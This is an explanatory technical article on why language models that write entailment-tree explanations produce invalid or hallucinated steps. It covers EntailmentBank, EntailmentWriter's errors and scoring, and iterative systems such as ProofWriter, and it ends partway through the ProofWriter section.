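# Hallucination and invalid reasoning in generated explanations: what goes wrong when reasoning trees are written as text

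## Entailment trees and how they are written as text

An entailment tree explains an answer through a branching argument. Its leaves are known facts, and its root, the hypothesis, is the statement that needs explaining, usually a question and its answer combined into one sentence. The sentences in between are intermediate conclusions. Each should follow from the sentences directly below it and can serve as a premise higher up.

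Researchers began training language models to write such trees in 2021, mainly for school science questions. The trees are useful because a reader who doubts an answer can trace the reasoning to find the inference that fails. Many of the inferences do fail. The models cite premises they were not given, and they draw conclusions that do not follow from the premises they cite. Researchers tend to call both faults hallucination.

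The text format may be partly responsible for hallucination and invalid reasoning. A language model generates text one token at a time, so the tree first has to be converted into a single string, a step called linearisation. Readers need to know how this works, and what counts as a good inference, to understand the systems.

### Entailment with more than one premise

In formal logic, a conclusion follows from its premises if it cannot be false while they are true. Textual entailment is looser. Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier (2017) adopt the field's usual definition in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises*, which is that a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would normally infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Readers use their own knowledge to make these inferences. For example, most people who read that some children are in a potato sack race will accept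 that the children are having fun, even though the text doesn't mention fun.

This looseness is a problem because people disagree about how much unstated knowledge an inference may rely on. Lai and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 10,000 items, with three possible labels (entailment, contradiction, neutral). When the final label was entailment, an average of 82% of the judges had chosen it. When it was neutral, meaning that the premises leave the matter open, only 42% had. Human judges are therefore least reliable at telling "this follows" from "this might be true", and anyone who rates a model's inferences as valid or invalid has to make that distinction.

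Most earlier entailment datasets had one premise per item. Lai and colleagues used four, all captions of the same photograph. In one item, the captions describe football players, one of whom is "waiting for the snap", and the hypothesis is that the team is waiting. Judges called the hypothesis neutral when they saw any single caption, but entailed when they saw all four. In about 22% of the 1,000 development items, none of the single-caption labels matched the label for the full set. A majority vote of the single-caption labels gave the right answer only 34.6% of the time, so combining premises is a different task from judging each one separately.

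Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, took the multi-premise inference and made it a building block. Each inference, or step, now has to name the sentences that it uses, and its conclusion can feed into a further step. Their opening example concerns volcanic eruptions. With simple wording filled in for the facts and the hypothesis, it looks like this:

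```
hypot: Eruptions can kill plants
├── sent4: Plants die without sunlight
└── int1: Eruptions block sunlight
    ├── sent2: Eruptions produce ash clouds
    └── sent5: Ash clouds block sunlight
```

The tree has two steps. The lower one combines sent2 and sent5 into the intermediate conclusion int1, and the upper one combines int1 with sent4 to reach the hypothesis. The list of available facts might also contain sent1, "Eruptions emit lava". A fact like this, which is true and on topic but not needed in the tree, is a distractor.

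### The tree as a string

Dalvi and colleagues write the same tree as one line:

```
sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot
```

The ampersand stands for "and", the arrow for "entails", and a semicolon separates the steps. Facts given in the input appear only as labels, so a model writing in this format cannot garble their wording. An intermediate conclusion is new, so its full text follows its label the first time the label occurs. The hypothesis is part of the input, so it too appears only as a label. The model therefore writes the text of int1 but not of the final conclusion, for which it only has to put `-> hypot` after some premises, whether or not they are sufficient.

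The string runs from the leaves to the root. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) calls this a post-order traversal. Every node comes after all of its children, so each conclusion appears after its premises.

One tree can still be written as several correct strings, because a string must put premises and steps in some order even where the tree doesn't specify one. For example, `sent5 & sent2` means the same as `sent2 & sent5`. The eruption tree has two steps with two premises each, so it has four correct strings. A slightly larger tree, in which int1 and int2 come from separate pairs of facts and together yield the hypothesis, has sixteen, because either of the first two steps can come first and each of the three steps has two premise orders. A training example contains only one of these strings. Yang and colleagues point out that this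 need not affect scoring, since a program can rebuild the tree from the string and compare trees. It does affect generation a little, because some of their own model's candidate steps differ only in the order of the premises.

The format also allows strings that don't correspond to any tree. A model can write `int1 & int2 -> hypot` without having produced an int2, or cite a sentence label that is missing from the input, and neither error is possible in a drawn tree.

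### The models that write the strings

The early systems mostly use a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that reads one string and writes another. T5, a text-to-text model from Google, is the usual choice. The input here is the hypothesis followed by the labelled facts, and the output is the linearised tree. Both consist of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If $x$ is the input and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the output tokens, the model assigns the output the probability

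$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each token depends on the whole input and on every token already written. After the model has written `sent2 & sent5 -> int1:`, the sentence it writes next should depend only on sent2 and sent5, but the formula doesn't enforce this. The model also has access to sent1, sent4 and the hypothesis it is meant to prove, and content from any of these can end up in the conclusion. The model cannot revise what it has written, so a badly chosen premise stays in the string and everything after it builds on it.

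The simplest way to produce a string from these probabilities is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token each time. This can miss the most likely string. If the first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, the pair has probability 0.30, but a first token with probability 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9 would have given 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping a fixed number of partial strings, called the beam, extending each one, and retaining the best results. Some systems apply beam search to whole inference steps instead of tokens. In either case, a high-scoring string can still contain a bad inference.

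Chain-of-thought prompting, which spread in 2022, produces less formal explanations than entailment trees. The user gets a general-purpose model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, typically by giving it a few worked examples or a short instruction. The result is ordinary prose, usually with no sentence labels and no explicit record of which earlier sentences support which later ones, so anyone checking a step must first work out its premises.

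### EntailmentBank

Training a model to write trees requires examples, and there was no collection of multistep trees until Dalvi and colleagues built EntailmentBank in 2021. They drew 1,840 questions at random from ARC, a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level, and had three trained student annotators write a tree for each correct answer. A program retrieved a pool of likely facts from WorldTree, an existing corpus of elementary science knowledge, and the annotators could add their own facts when the pool lacked something they needed. A second annotator reviewed the steps. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole dataset took about 600 paid hours.

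The instructions were to write small steps that make one inference each, and to include all the knowledge that a young child would need. This is a sensible way to offset the looseness of textual entailment, because the leaves then contain background knowledge that readers would otherwise have to supply.

The dataset contains 5,881 steps. An average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps. (The paper's introduction gives 6.6 and 2.7, but the totals fit the larger figures.) Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the rest have between 3 and 17. There are 1,313 trees for training, 187 for development and 340 for testing.

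Dalvi and colleagues also sorted 100 training steps by the reasoning they require. In 42%, one term replaces another. For example, light bounces off reflective objects and a mirror is a reflective object, so light bounces off a mirror. Another 33% apply a general rule to a case, and 15% merge the details of two facts. The rest infer a class from properties, pass a property on, or put events in order. Some of these human-written steps are rather loose, so a model that learns from them does not learn strict deduction. One step goes from the premises that an animal's shell is usually hard and that hard things can protect to the conclusion that a shell is "usually hard for protection", which adds a purpose that neither premise mentions.

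The benchmark has three tasks, which differ in the facts that come with the hypothesis.

- **Task 1** supplies exactly the leaves of the reference tree. The model only has to arrange them and write the intermediate conclusions.
- **Task 2** mixes the leaves with distractors. The task definition says 15 to 20 of them, the results section of the same paper speaks of 30 sentences in total, and Yang and colleagues count 25 in total.
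- **Task 3** supplies a whole corpus, about 12,000 sentences by Yang and colleagues' count. That is too much text for T5, so in practice a separate retriever first picks 25 sentences.

For automatic scoring, Dalvi and colleagues treat the reference tree as the only correct one, apart from reorderings. In Task 3, they delete corpus sentences that resemble the reference leaves so that a model cannot build an equally good tree from near-duplicates. A program first matches each intermediate conclusion in the generated tree to the reference conclusion whose supporting leaves overlap most with its own, as measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of shared leaves divided by the number of distinct leaves across both sets). It then gives each of three aspects of the tree an F1 score, which balances the share of the model's items that are right against the share of the reference items that the model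 found, and an AllCorrect score, which is 1 if that aspect is perfect and 0 otherwise.

An example shows what these scores capture. Suppose that a model gets the eruption tree slightly wrong and cites the lava fact in place of the fact that ash blocks sunlight:

```
sent1 & sent2 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot
```

| Score | What the program compares | F1 here | AllCorrect here |
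|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | the sets of given facts in the two trees | 0.67 | 0 |
| Steps | the premise labels of each step | 0.50 | 0 |
| Intermediates | the wording of matched conclusions | 1.00 | 1 |
| Overall | all of the above together | – | 0 |

The intermediate conclusion gets full marks because its wording matches the reference, whether or not it follows from lava and ash clouds. The comparison uses BLEURT, a trained measure of sentence similarity, and counts any pair scoring above 0.28 as a match. Dalvi and colleagues chose that threshold using hand-labelled pairs, and it achieved an F1 of 89% on held-out pairs. BLEURT with this threshold is therefore a decent test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, but neither it nor the other scores test whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

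Later papers compare systems on Overall AllCorrect, the strictest measure. EntailmentWriter, the baseline system that Dalvi and colleagues trained on the dataset, scores 35.3% on Task 1, 25.6% on Task 2 and 2.9% on Task 3. These scores underestimate the quality of the trees, at least on Task 1. If the reference derives the hypothesis from three facts in one step, and the model combines two of them first and then adds the third, the model scores 100% on leaves and 0% on steps, though its tree may be just as good. When Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 Task 1 trees by hand, they judged 58% to be fully correct, against the 35.6% that they cite for the automatic comparison. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and a difference of a few points in Overall AllCorrect between two systems may partly reflect how closely each one imitates the annotators' habits.

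### Connected traces and valid traces

Scores against a reference tree do not show what makes reasoning good in its own right. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) give four definitions that do, without using a reference tree. They wrote the definitions for Selection-Inference, a system that selects its premises by label before making an inference, but the definitions apply to any system that reasons in steps.

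1. A **reasoning step**, $\langle s, i \rangle$, joins a group of premises $s$, which they call the selection, to one conclusion $i$, the inference.
2. A **reasoning trace**, $\langle C, \mathcal{T} \rangle$, consists of the given statements $C$, or context, together with the steps $\mathcal{T}$ in their order.
3. A trace is **connected** if every statement in every selection $s_k$ either belongs to $C$ or is the inference $i_j$ of an earlier step, with $j < k$.
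4. A trace is **valid** if it is connected and, in every step, $i$ logically follows from $s$.

Let the context be the four facts about eruptions and the two inferences be those of the original tree. With the selections {sent2, sent5} and {sent4, int1}, the trace is valid. Now change the first selection to {sent1, sent4}:

```
Eruptions emit lava + Plants die without sunlight
    -> Eruptions block sunlight
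Plants die without sunlight + Eruptions block sunlight
    -> Eruptions can kill plants
```

Every premise is either a given fact or an earlier inference, so the trace is connected. Both conclusions are true, and the second step is as good as it was before. But the first step is wrong, because facts about lava and the needs of plants don't imply that eruptions block sunlight, and this makes the trace invalid. The step omits sent2 and sent5, which are both in the context and together would support its conclusion.

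A trace can also be invalid when each of its steps is sound. Suppose the first selection is sent2 together with "Ash clouds hide the sun", a sentence that does not appear in the context. The inference now follows well enough, but the trace is not connected because it uses an invented premise, so it is invalid by the fourth definition.

Of the two conditions, connectedness is much easier to enforce in practice. A few lines of code can check whether a trace is connected, and a system needs no check if its model can choose premises only by label from a list of real labels. A person or another model has to judge whether a conclusion follows, and these judgments are subject to the disagreement that Lai and colleagues measured. The made-up tree from the scoring example, for instance, infers from lava and ash clouds that eruptions block sunlight. A logician would reject this inference, but an ordinary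 reader who knows that ash blocks daylight might accept it.

Premise copying raises a different problem, because the conclusion follows from the premises but adds nothing to them. For example, a step that selects sent2 and sent5 and then repeats sent5 as its conclusion is valid under the fourth definition. Dalvi and colleagues count repetition as a failure, while Yang and colleagues describe such steps as technically valid but not useful. Two studies can therefore report different rates of valid steps for much the same output.

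### Two senses of "unfaithful"

Papers on generated explanations often use "unfaithful" for two separate defects. One is an invalid step, in which the conclusion does not follow from its premises. The other is a failure to accurately reflect the process by which the model reached its answer, which is the sense Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg use in a much-cited 2020 paper. An explanation can be convincing, and even logically flawless, but still unfaithful in this second sense.

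EntailmentBank's models receive the question and the correct answer as part of their input, then write a tree that leads to that answer. The tree may be valid in every step, but it cannot be a record of how the system found the answer, because the system was given it. Conversely, a program that computes its answer from a faulty inference and displays that inference gives an accurate account of bad reasoning.

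Creswell and Shanahan use "faithful" in a sense that overlaps with both. They say a system reasons faithfully if its underlying computations mirror the standard definition of logical validity, so that the steps it shows are the steps that produce the answer. This definition describes how the system works internally, and it guarantees valid traces only if the component that draws the inferences draws them correctly.

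## EntailmentWriter: a whole tree written in one pass

Dalvi and colleagues trained EntailmentWriter to find out how much of the EntailmentBank task an ordinary language model could do. It is a T5 model that reads the hypothesis and the facts, then writes the complete linearised tree in one pass, with no separate parts for choosing premises, drawing conclusions or checking them. Later systems use it as their baseline and try to remove its errors.

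### The model and its training

EntailmentWriter's design comes from ProofWriter, an earlier system that wrote proofs over simple artificial sentences. Dalvi and colleagues applied ProofWriter's "all-at-once" mode to science facts, using the largest version of T5, which has 11 billion parameters. They needed no new architecture, because a tree can be written out as a sequence of text, and T5 was built to handle many different text tasks with one loss function and one decoding procedure (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*).

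The input is a single string containing the question, the correct answer, the hypothesis and the labelled facts. The question and answer are redundant, since the hypothesis already combines them. Yang and colleagues trained a single-pass model, using a smaller T5, both with and without the question and answer. It scored 27.5% with them and 27.1% without them on Task 2, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. The hypothesis alone seems to be enough to specify where the tree should end.

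In training, the model receives an input $x$ together with the annotators' string for it, $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make that string more probable. It does this by minimising

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Every label, arrow and word contributes to this sum, but no term measures whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The training strings also contain only trees that the annotators considered correct, so none of them includes a step marked as invalid.

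Dalvi and colleagues trained the model for up to 40,000 updates of eight examples each and kept the version that did best on the development set, which came after 16,000 updates for Task 1 and 32,000 for Task 2. There are only 1,313 training trees, so each was used in training around a hundred times or more. For Task 3 they reused the Task 2 model. The retriever that supplied the input for Task 3 found 66.1% of the necessary facts on average.

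### Scores and tree size

Overall AllCorrect measures only how often EntailmentWriter gets a whole tree right. The separate scores for leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions better indicate where it fails.

| Score (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves F1 | 99.0 | 89.1 | 39.9 |
| Leaves AllCorrect | 89.4 | 48.8 | 3.8 |
| Steps F1 | 51.5 | 41.4 | 7.4 |
| Steps AllCorrect | 38.2 | 27.7 | 2.9 |
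| Intermediates F1 | 71.2 | 66.2 | 35.9 |
| Intermediates AllCorrect | 38.5 | 31.5 | 7.1 |
| Overall AllCorrect | 35.3 | 25.6 | 2.9 |

These are the corrected figures, which Yang and colleagues reprint. *METGEN* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a bug in the original scoring code. The code gave full marks for intermediate conclusions if every conclusion in the generated tree matched the reference, even if the tree left out some of the reference's conclusions. Fixing the bug lowered Intermediates AllCorrect on Task 1 from 52.9% to 38.5%.

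To get the leaves right in Task 1, the model only has to use all the facts it is given, but in about one tree in ten it leaves out a fact or cites a label that was not in the input. It does much worse at combining the facts, grouping them as the annotators did in only 38.2% of trees. In Task 2, distractors reduce the share of trees with perfect leaves to 48.8%. Poor retrieval explains much of the drop in Task 3. Hong and colleagues found that the retrieved sentences lacked a necessary fact for 68% of the questions, so even a perfect tree writer could not have scored above 32%.

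The Task 2 score also depends heavily on the size of the reference tree:

| Steps in reference tree | Test questions | Leaves AllCorrect (%) | Overall AllCorrect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 87.4 | 79.3 |
| 2 | 84 | 58.3 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 52 | 32.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 38 | 31.6 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 28 | 32.1 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 51 | 5.9 | 0 |

EntailmentWriter gets 87 of the 340 trees right (25.6%), and 69 of those have a single step. A one-step tree has no intermediate conclusion, so the model only has to pick the right premises and write `-> hypot` after them. The 253 trees with more than one step require it to write at least one intermediate conclusion, and it gets 18 of them (7%) right. The overall score therefore mostly measures premise selection.

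Accumulating errors cannot fully explain such a steep fall. If each step succeeded independently at the 79.3% rate of the one-step trees, 63% of the two-step trees and 50% of the three-step trees would be correct. Writing an intermediate conclusion is also harder than finishing a tree, and the scoring is stricter on larger trees.

Dalvi and colleagues also tested the Task 2 model, without further training, on eQASC, a dataset of one-step explanations for other science questions. It scored 26%, far below its 79.3% on EntailmentBank's one-step trees. But eQASC doesn't list every valid explanation, so some trees counted as wrong may have been valid.

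### Errors in single steps

The automatic scores do not measure whether a conclusion follows, so Dalvi and colleagues read 100 steps themselves, drawn at random from development-set trees that did not match the reference. Of these, 30% were correct and another 13% were nearly correct, so a tree that scores zero can still contain sound reasoning. The sample leaves out all the perfect trees, so it understates the model's accuracy, though perhaps not by much. In two later studies, human raters accepted 38% (Hong and colleagues) and 43% (Yang and colleagues) of steps from a smaller EntailmentWriter.

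Dalvi and colleagues sorted the failures into three classes:

- **Invalid entailment (47%).** The conclusion does not follow from the cited premises. In these cases, the model relied on knowledge that the step did not cite but that was present elsewhere in the input.
- **Repetition (41%).** The conclusion only restates one of the premises. This is premise copying.
- **Mis-evaluation and irrelevance (12%).** The conclusion is correct, but it differs from the reference or does not help to prove the hypothesis.

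The last class is partly a fault of the scoring. Nearly nine in ten failures are unsupported conclusions or copies, though the balance between the two varies between systems. Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, applied the same classes to their own system and found 56% unsupported conclusions but only 17% copies.

Hong and colleagues divided the errors differently, separating out the invalid steps that are easiest to repair. These steps have a missing premise and would become valid if they cited one more fact from the input. They made up 17% of all EntailmentWriter's steps in the sample. The model apparently used the missing fact but didn't cite it, so the tree gives an incomplete account of where the conclusion came from.

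### Errors in whole trees

Dalvi and colleagues examined another 50 imperfect trees from the development set to see how such errors affect a whole argument. About half had wrong or missing leaves. In one example, the question is why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide, and the answer is that this helps them find food. The generated tree omits the supplied fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, so it cannot establish that animals are food for mosquitoes. Without that step, it doesn't explain why a mosquito would follow an animal's breath.

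In about 20% of the trees, the leaves were right but the model combined them wrongly. One of these trees was supposed to explain the answer that a person cannot see someone in a dark room. The model took the premises that a person is in a dark room and that a person is looking into the dark room, and concluded that "the person outside can see the person in the dark room". This does not follow from the premises, and it contradicts the answer.

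Two of the 50 trees were disconnected, meaning they contained an intermediate conclusion that no later step used. In fewer than 5%, the steps had the right structure but an intermediate conclusion was wrong. In Dalvi and colleagues' example, the hypothesis is that compression waves cause objects to move in the same direction as the wave. Where the reference tree concludes that "longitudinal waves are also called compression waves", the model wrote the hypothesis instead. The argument is circular because the model then used this statement as a premise when it derived the hypothesis in the final step.

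The remaining trees, about a quarter of the sample, were valid but did not match the reference.

### What the model can draw on when it writes a conclusion

Most of these errors have a plausible explanation in the way the model assigns probabilities. Let $h$ be the hypothesis (including the question and answer) and $C$ the supplied facts. The $k$-th step consists of the premise labels $s_k$ and the conclusion $c_k$, and $T_{<k}$ stands for all the steps before it. Grouping the token probabilities by step gives the probability of a tree $T$ with $K$ steps:

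$$p(T \mid h, C) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(s_k \mid h, C, T_{<k}) \; p(c_k \mid s_k, h, C, T_{<k}).$$

The first factor is premise selection. Having access to everything helps the model here, because it can select the useful facts only if its input includes what it has to prove.

The second factor is the inference, and here the same access causes trouble. Whether $c_k$ follows depends only on the sentences that $s_k$ cites. A model that performed nothing but the inference would use

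$$p(c_k \mid \text{the sentences cited in } s_k).$$

Bostrom, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Generation of Natural Language Deductions*, built single-step models of this form. EntailmentWriter's version also conditions on the hypothesis, the uncited facts and the earlier steps.

Citing a fact does not restrict what the model can use. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that every output token in T5 can attend to (take information from) all input tokens and all earlier output tokens. The model has to learn from examples to look up the cited facts and ignore the rest.

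The examples teach this imperfectly. The annotators knew the hypothesis and wrote intermediate conclusions that led to it, so words in the hypothesis help predict words in the conclusions. In the eruption tree, for example, both the hypothesis and int1 begin with "Eruptions". The loss rewards a correct word equally whether the model took it from a cited premise or from the hypothesis.

Access to the hypothesis can help, because the same premises usually support several conclusions and the model needs to choose one that leads towards the goal. For example, from the facts that eruptions produce ash clouds and ash clouds block sunlight, one could conclude that some clouds block sunlight, which is true but doesn't help explain why plants die. But nothing prevents the model from also using the hypothesis to supply the content of a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises.

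### Four ways to go wrong

The hypothesis can leak into the conclusion. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the hypothesis is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. EntailmentWriter cited two premises, that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a moon phase occurs 28 days after the last time it occurred. It concluded that "the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2," though neither premise mentions June. A valid conclusion would have been that the next new moon will occur 28 days after the last one.

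Yang and colleagues attribute the word "June" to the hypothesis. This is plausible, but the hypothesis gives the date as June 30, not June 2. The model got June 2 from outside the cited premises, but the exact source is uncertain. It could have taken the date from the question or from a fact it did not cite, or worked backwards from June 30.

The compression-wave tree is a clearer case because the model reproduced the whole hypothesis. Something similar happens with a variant that Dalvi and colleagues trained to write the whole tree from only a question and answer, inventing every leaf premise. They judged about 35% of a sample of its trees to be valid and informative. About a quarter of the others were valid but largely repeated the question and answer.

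The model produces a reasonable sentence from several facts but cites only some of them. Dalvi and colleagues describe this kind of error in their largest class of failures, and it also fits the missing premises that Hong and colleagues counted. Nothing in the training loss ties the labels of the cited facts to the sentence that follows, except that they tend to go together in the annotators' trees.

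The dark-room step is harder to explain. If the model had simply steered towards its goal, it would have concluded that the person outside *cannot* see the person inside. It may have taken the topic of seeing from the question without the negative answer, but this is a guess. It could equally have misinterpreted the two premises.

Yang and colleagues think that EntailmentWriter copies a premise when a conclusion is hard to generate. In their other example, the hypothesis is that planting trees prevents soil from washing away. The cited premises are that planting trees increases the amount of trees in an environment and that tree roots reduce soil erosion. EntailmentWriter's conclusion repeated the first premise with a grammatical slip ("Plants trees increases..."). A useful conclusion would be that planting trees reduces soil erosion, but the reader would have to accept that more trees mean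 more roots.

The arithmetic of likelihood makes this understandable. Imagine that a model gives 25% probability to a copy of the premise and 15% to each of five ways of phrasing a real inference. It is then 75% likely to be right if it draws a real inference, but a decoder that always picks the single most probable sentence will output the copy. (The numbers are made up, and real models choose token by token, but the same thing can happen there.)

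Dalvi and colleagues blame the training data, in which conclusions often share many words with their premises. Bostrom and colleagues' 2021 experiments support this explanation. They trained one comparison model on about 103,000 sentence pairs labelled as entailment, where high word overlap is common. When it had to combine two premises by substitution, only 6% of its conclusions were both valid and not just repetition. A model trained on examples built to require real inferences reached 87%. In preliminary trials, copying was also more common when the training premises were less varied in wording.

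None of these models was given a goal, and each wrote only one sentence at a time. Copying can therefore occur without a visible hypothesis or single-pass generation, and hiding the hypothesis would probably not eliminate it. Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, note that single-step models tend to "back off" to copying if their premises don't fit together, so a badly chosen pair of premises may be enough to cause copying.

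Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues point out that EntailmentWriter can declare the hypothesis proved before the tree contains enough evidence. After an arrow, the model generates either another intermediate conclusion or `hypot`, which marks the hypothesis as proved. This is an ordinary token choice, and nothing prevents `hypot` from coming too early. Every training string ends with `-> hypot`, and every training hypothesis is provable from its facts, so the training data contains no examples in which the proof should be left unfinished.

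There is some evidence that it does come early. The reference trees in the development set average 3.2 steps, but those from Yang and colleagues' reimplementation of the single-pass method average 2.6. This is what one would expect from a model that skips steps, although a tree can also be shorter because it validly merges two steps. Disconnected trees have a similar cause. The probability formula doesn't require a later step to use an intermediate conclusion, so the model can write one and never use it.

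### How far the evidence goes

The probability formula and T5's attention pattern show that the hypothesis and the uncited facts can influence a conclusion, but not how often they cause an invalid one. Dalvi and colleagues inferred the cause of invalid conclusions by reading the outputs, as did Yang and colleagues. Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to diagnose why a given step went wrong, because an end-to-end model attends to all the premises and the hypothesis at every step.

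A direct test of the diagnosis would keep the cited premises and the earlier text fixed, change the hypothesis, and see whether the conclusion changes. Dalvi and colleagues did not run one. They suggest improvements that follow from the diagnosis, including writing one step at a time and adding a module to check each entailment, but these don't test it. Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues tested a related prediction and found that a single-pass model's confidence in its trees was nearly as high for false hypotheses as for true ones.

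Researchers have since made more direct measurements on newer models, which write free-form reasoning instead of trees. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, compare a model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view. For a question $Q$, an answer $A$ and a reasoning text $R$, they define trajectory anchoring as

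$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t=1}^{|R|} \Big[ H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big) \Big],$$

where $R_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$ and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A high value means that knowing the answer settles many of the model's word choices. When Peng and colleagues told a model not to reveal the answer until the end, the reasoning shared fewer words with the answer, but trajectory anchoring went up. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it.

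If the same holds for entailment trees, counting the words that a conclusion shares with the hypothesis would be a poor way to detect leakage. A high value of the measure shows that a derivation depends on the answer, but not that it is invalid, because a valid derivation written towards a known answer would also leave the model with fewer choices.

Some newer language models have a similar habit of stating the goal too early. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on reasoning that another model wrote either with or without being given the answer. None of the trained models were given the answer at test time, but those trained on answer-aware reasoning still gave the correct answer within the first fifth of their reasoning in 45–49% of cases, compared with about 36% for the others. EntailmentBank's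 annotators also always knew the hypothesis when they wrote their trees, but the effect may not carry over to reasoning written by people.

### Valid trees that score zero

Some of EntailmentWriter's trees are valid but count as failures because their structure differs from the reference. This is the main reason Dalvi and colleagues' own rating of Task 1 trees (58% correct) was so far above the automatic score. In one of their examples, the hypothesis is that the shape of chocolate changes when it melts. The model and the annotators used the same facts about solids, liquids and melting but grouped them differently and drew different intermediate conclusions. The automatic score gives the model no credit for its steps, even though both trees are valid.

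The number of possible trees grows quickly with the number of facts. Three facts can form four trees, because the model can use all three in one step or begin with any of the three pairs. Four facts can form 26 trees, and five can form 236. Most of these trees will make no sense for a given set of facts, but the scoring accepts only one. This must account for part of the drop in scores for larger trees, although it can't explain the missing leaves.

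The size of the gap is uncertain. With 50 trees, the 58% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction. Hong and colleagues had three students judge trees for 100 test questions, using the smaller T5-large version of EntailmentWriter, and found a smaller gap:

| EntailmentWriter (T5-large) | Matches the reference | Valid according to human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 35% | 46% |
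| Task 2 | 21% | 26% |

The gap can be larger for other systems. *RLET* (2022) describes a system that always combines exactly two statements. On the first 50 Task 1 test examples, 48% of its trees had the same structure as the reference, but human judges found the structure valid in 76%. About a quarter of the reference trees in the test set contain a step with three or more premises, and a system like RLET cannot match these even when its reasoning is valid.

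The scoring can also give a model too much credit. Hong and colleagues show a tree that combines a relevant fact with a distractor and draws an invalid conclusion, but still gets a perfect Intermediates F1. The scoring program treats the hypothesis at the root as an intermediate conclusion, and it matched the invalid conclusion to the hypothesis because their wording was similar enough. This helps explain how EntailmentWriter can have an Intermediates F1 of 35.9% on Task 3 with a Steps F1 of only 7.4%. The error doesn't affect Overall AllCorrect, because a wrong premise alone reduces that score to zero.

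When there are distractors, lenient human judges accept far fewer of the trees that stricter scoring rejects. On Task 2, they raised the smaller model's score by only five points and rejected 74% of the trees.

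## ProofWriter, FaiRR and SCSearch: drawing conclusions without seeing the goal

EntailmentWriter has the hypothesis and every supplied fact in its input whenever it writes a conclusion, so an inference that should rest only on its premises can include content from either. ProofWriter, FaiRR and SCSearch, published between 2020 and 2022, do not give the hypothesis, or goal, to the component that writes conclusions. In FaiRR and SCSearch, that component receives only the chosen premises. All three systems produce one inference per run and add its conclusion to the available statements before the next run.

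| System | Input for choosing premises | Input for writing the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | goal, all facts, earlier steps | goal, all facts, earlier steps |
| ProofWriter (iterative) | all facts and rules, earlier conclusions | all facts and rules, earlier conclusions |
| FaiRR | goal, all facts and rules, earlier conclusions | one rule and the chosen facts |
| SCSearch | goal and a candidate pair of statements | the chosen pair |

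### ProofWriter in artificial rule worlds

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) uses small invented worlds, each a list of facts, such as "Charlie is blue", and rules, such as "If someone is blue then they are kind". A program generated the worlds from formal logic and turned them into English with templates, so it could also work out everything that follows from them and every correct proof. People therefore don't have to judge whether an inference is valid, as they do in EntailmentBank.

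The system receives a world and a statement such as "Charlie is quiet", and has to decide whether the statement is true and prove it. One proof runs like this:

```
Charlie is blue + If someone is blue then they are kind
    -> Charlie is kind
Charlie is kind + Kind people are young
    -> Charlie is young
Charlie is big + Charlie is young
  + If someone is big and young then they are quiet
    -> Charlie is quiet
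```

This proof has depth 3 because its longest chain applies three rules. The datasets have a closed-world version, in which a statement without a proof counts as false, and an open-world version, which allows the answer "unknown".

Tafjord and colleagues built two versions of ProofWriter, both on the 11-billion-parameter T5. The all-at-once version, on which EntailmentWriter was later based, takes the world and the question and generates the answer and the whole proof in one pass. The iterative version receives the world and a fixed request for one inference, but not the question. It outputs a new statement followed by the labels of the sentences that support it. A program adds the statement to the world and runs the model again, until the model outputs "None" because nothing new follows. The program looks for the question among the accumulated statements only after this process ends, then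 assembles a proof from the recorded steps.

If a world $C$ implies three statements, the iterative model learns from four examples:

$$C \to I_1, \qquad C, I_1 \to I_2, \qquad C, I_1, I_2 \to I_3, \qquad C, I_1, I_2, I_3 \to \text{None}.$$

The two versions do about equally well on proofs no deeper than those in training. Tafjord and colleagues then trained both on worlds with questions up to depth 3 and tested them on questions up to depth 5. A proof counts only if it exactly matches one of the correct proofs.

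| Proof depth | All-at-once, closed world (%) | Iterative, closed world (%) | All-at-once, open world (%) | Iterative, open world (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.4 | 90.4 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 88.9 | 71.4 | 96.5 |
| 5 | 27.4 | 87.8 | 35.1 | 86.4 |

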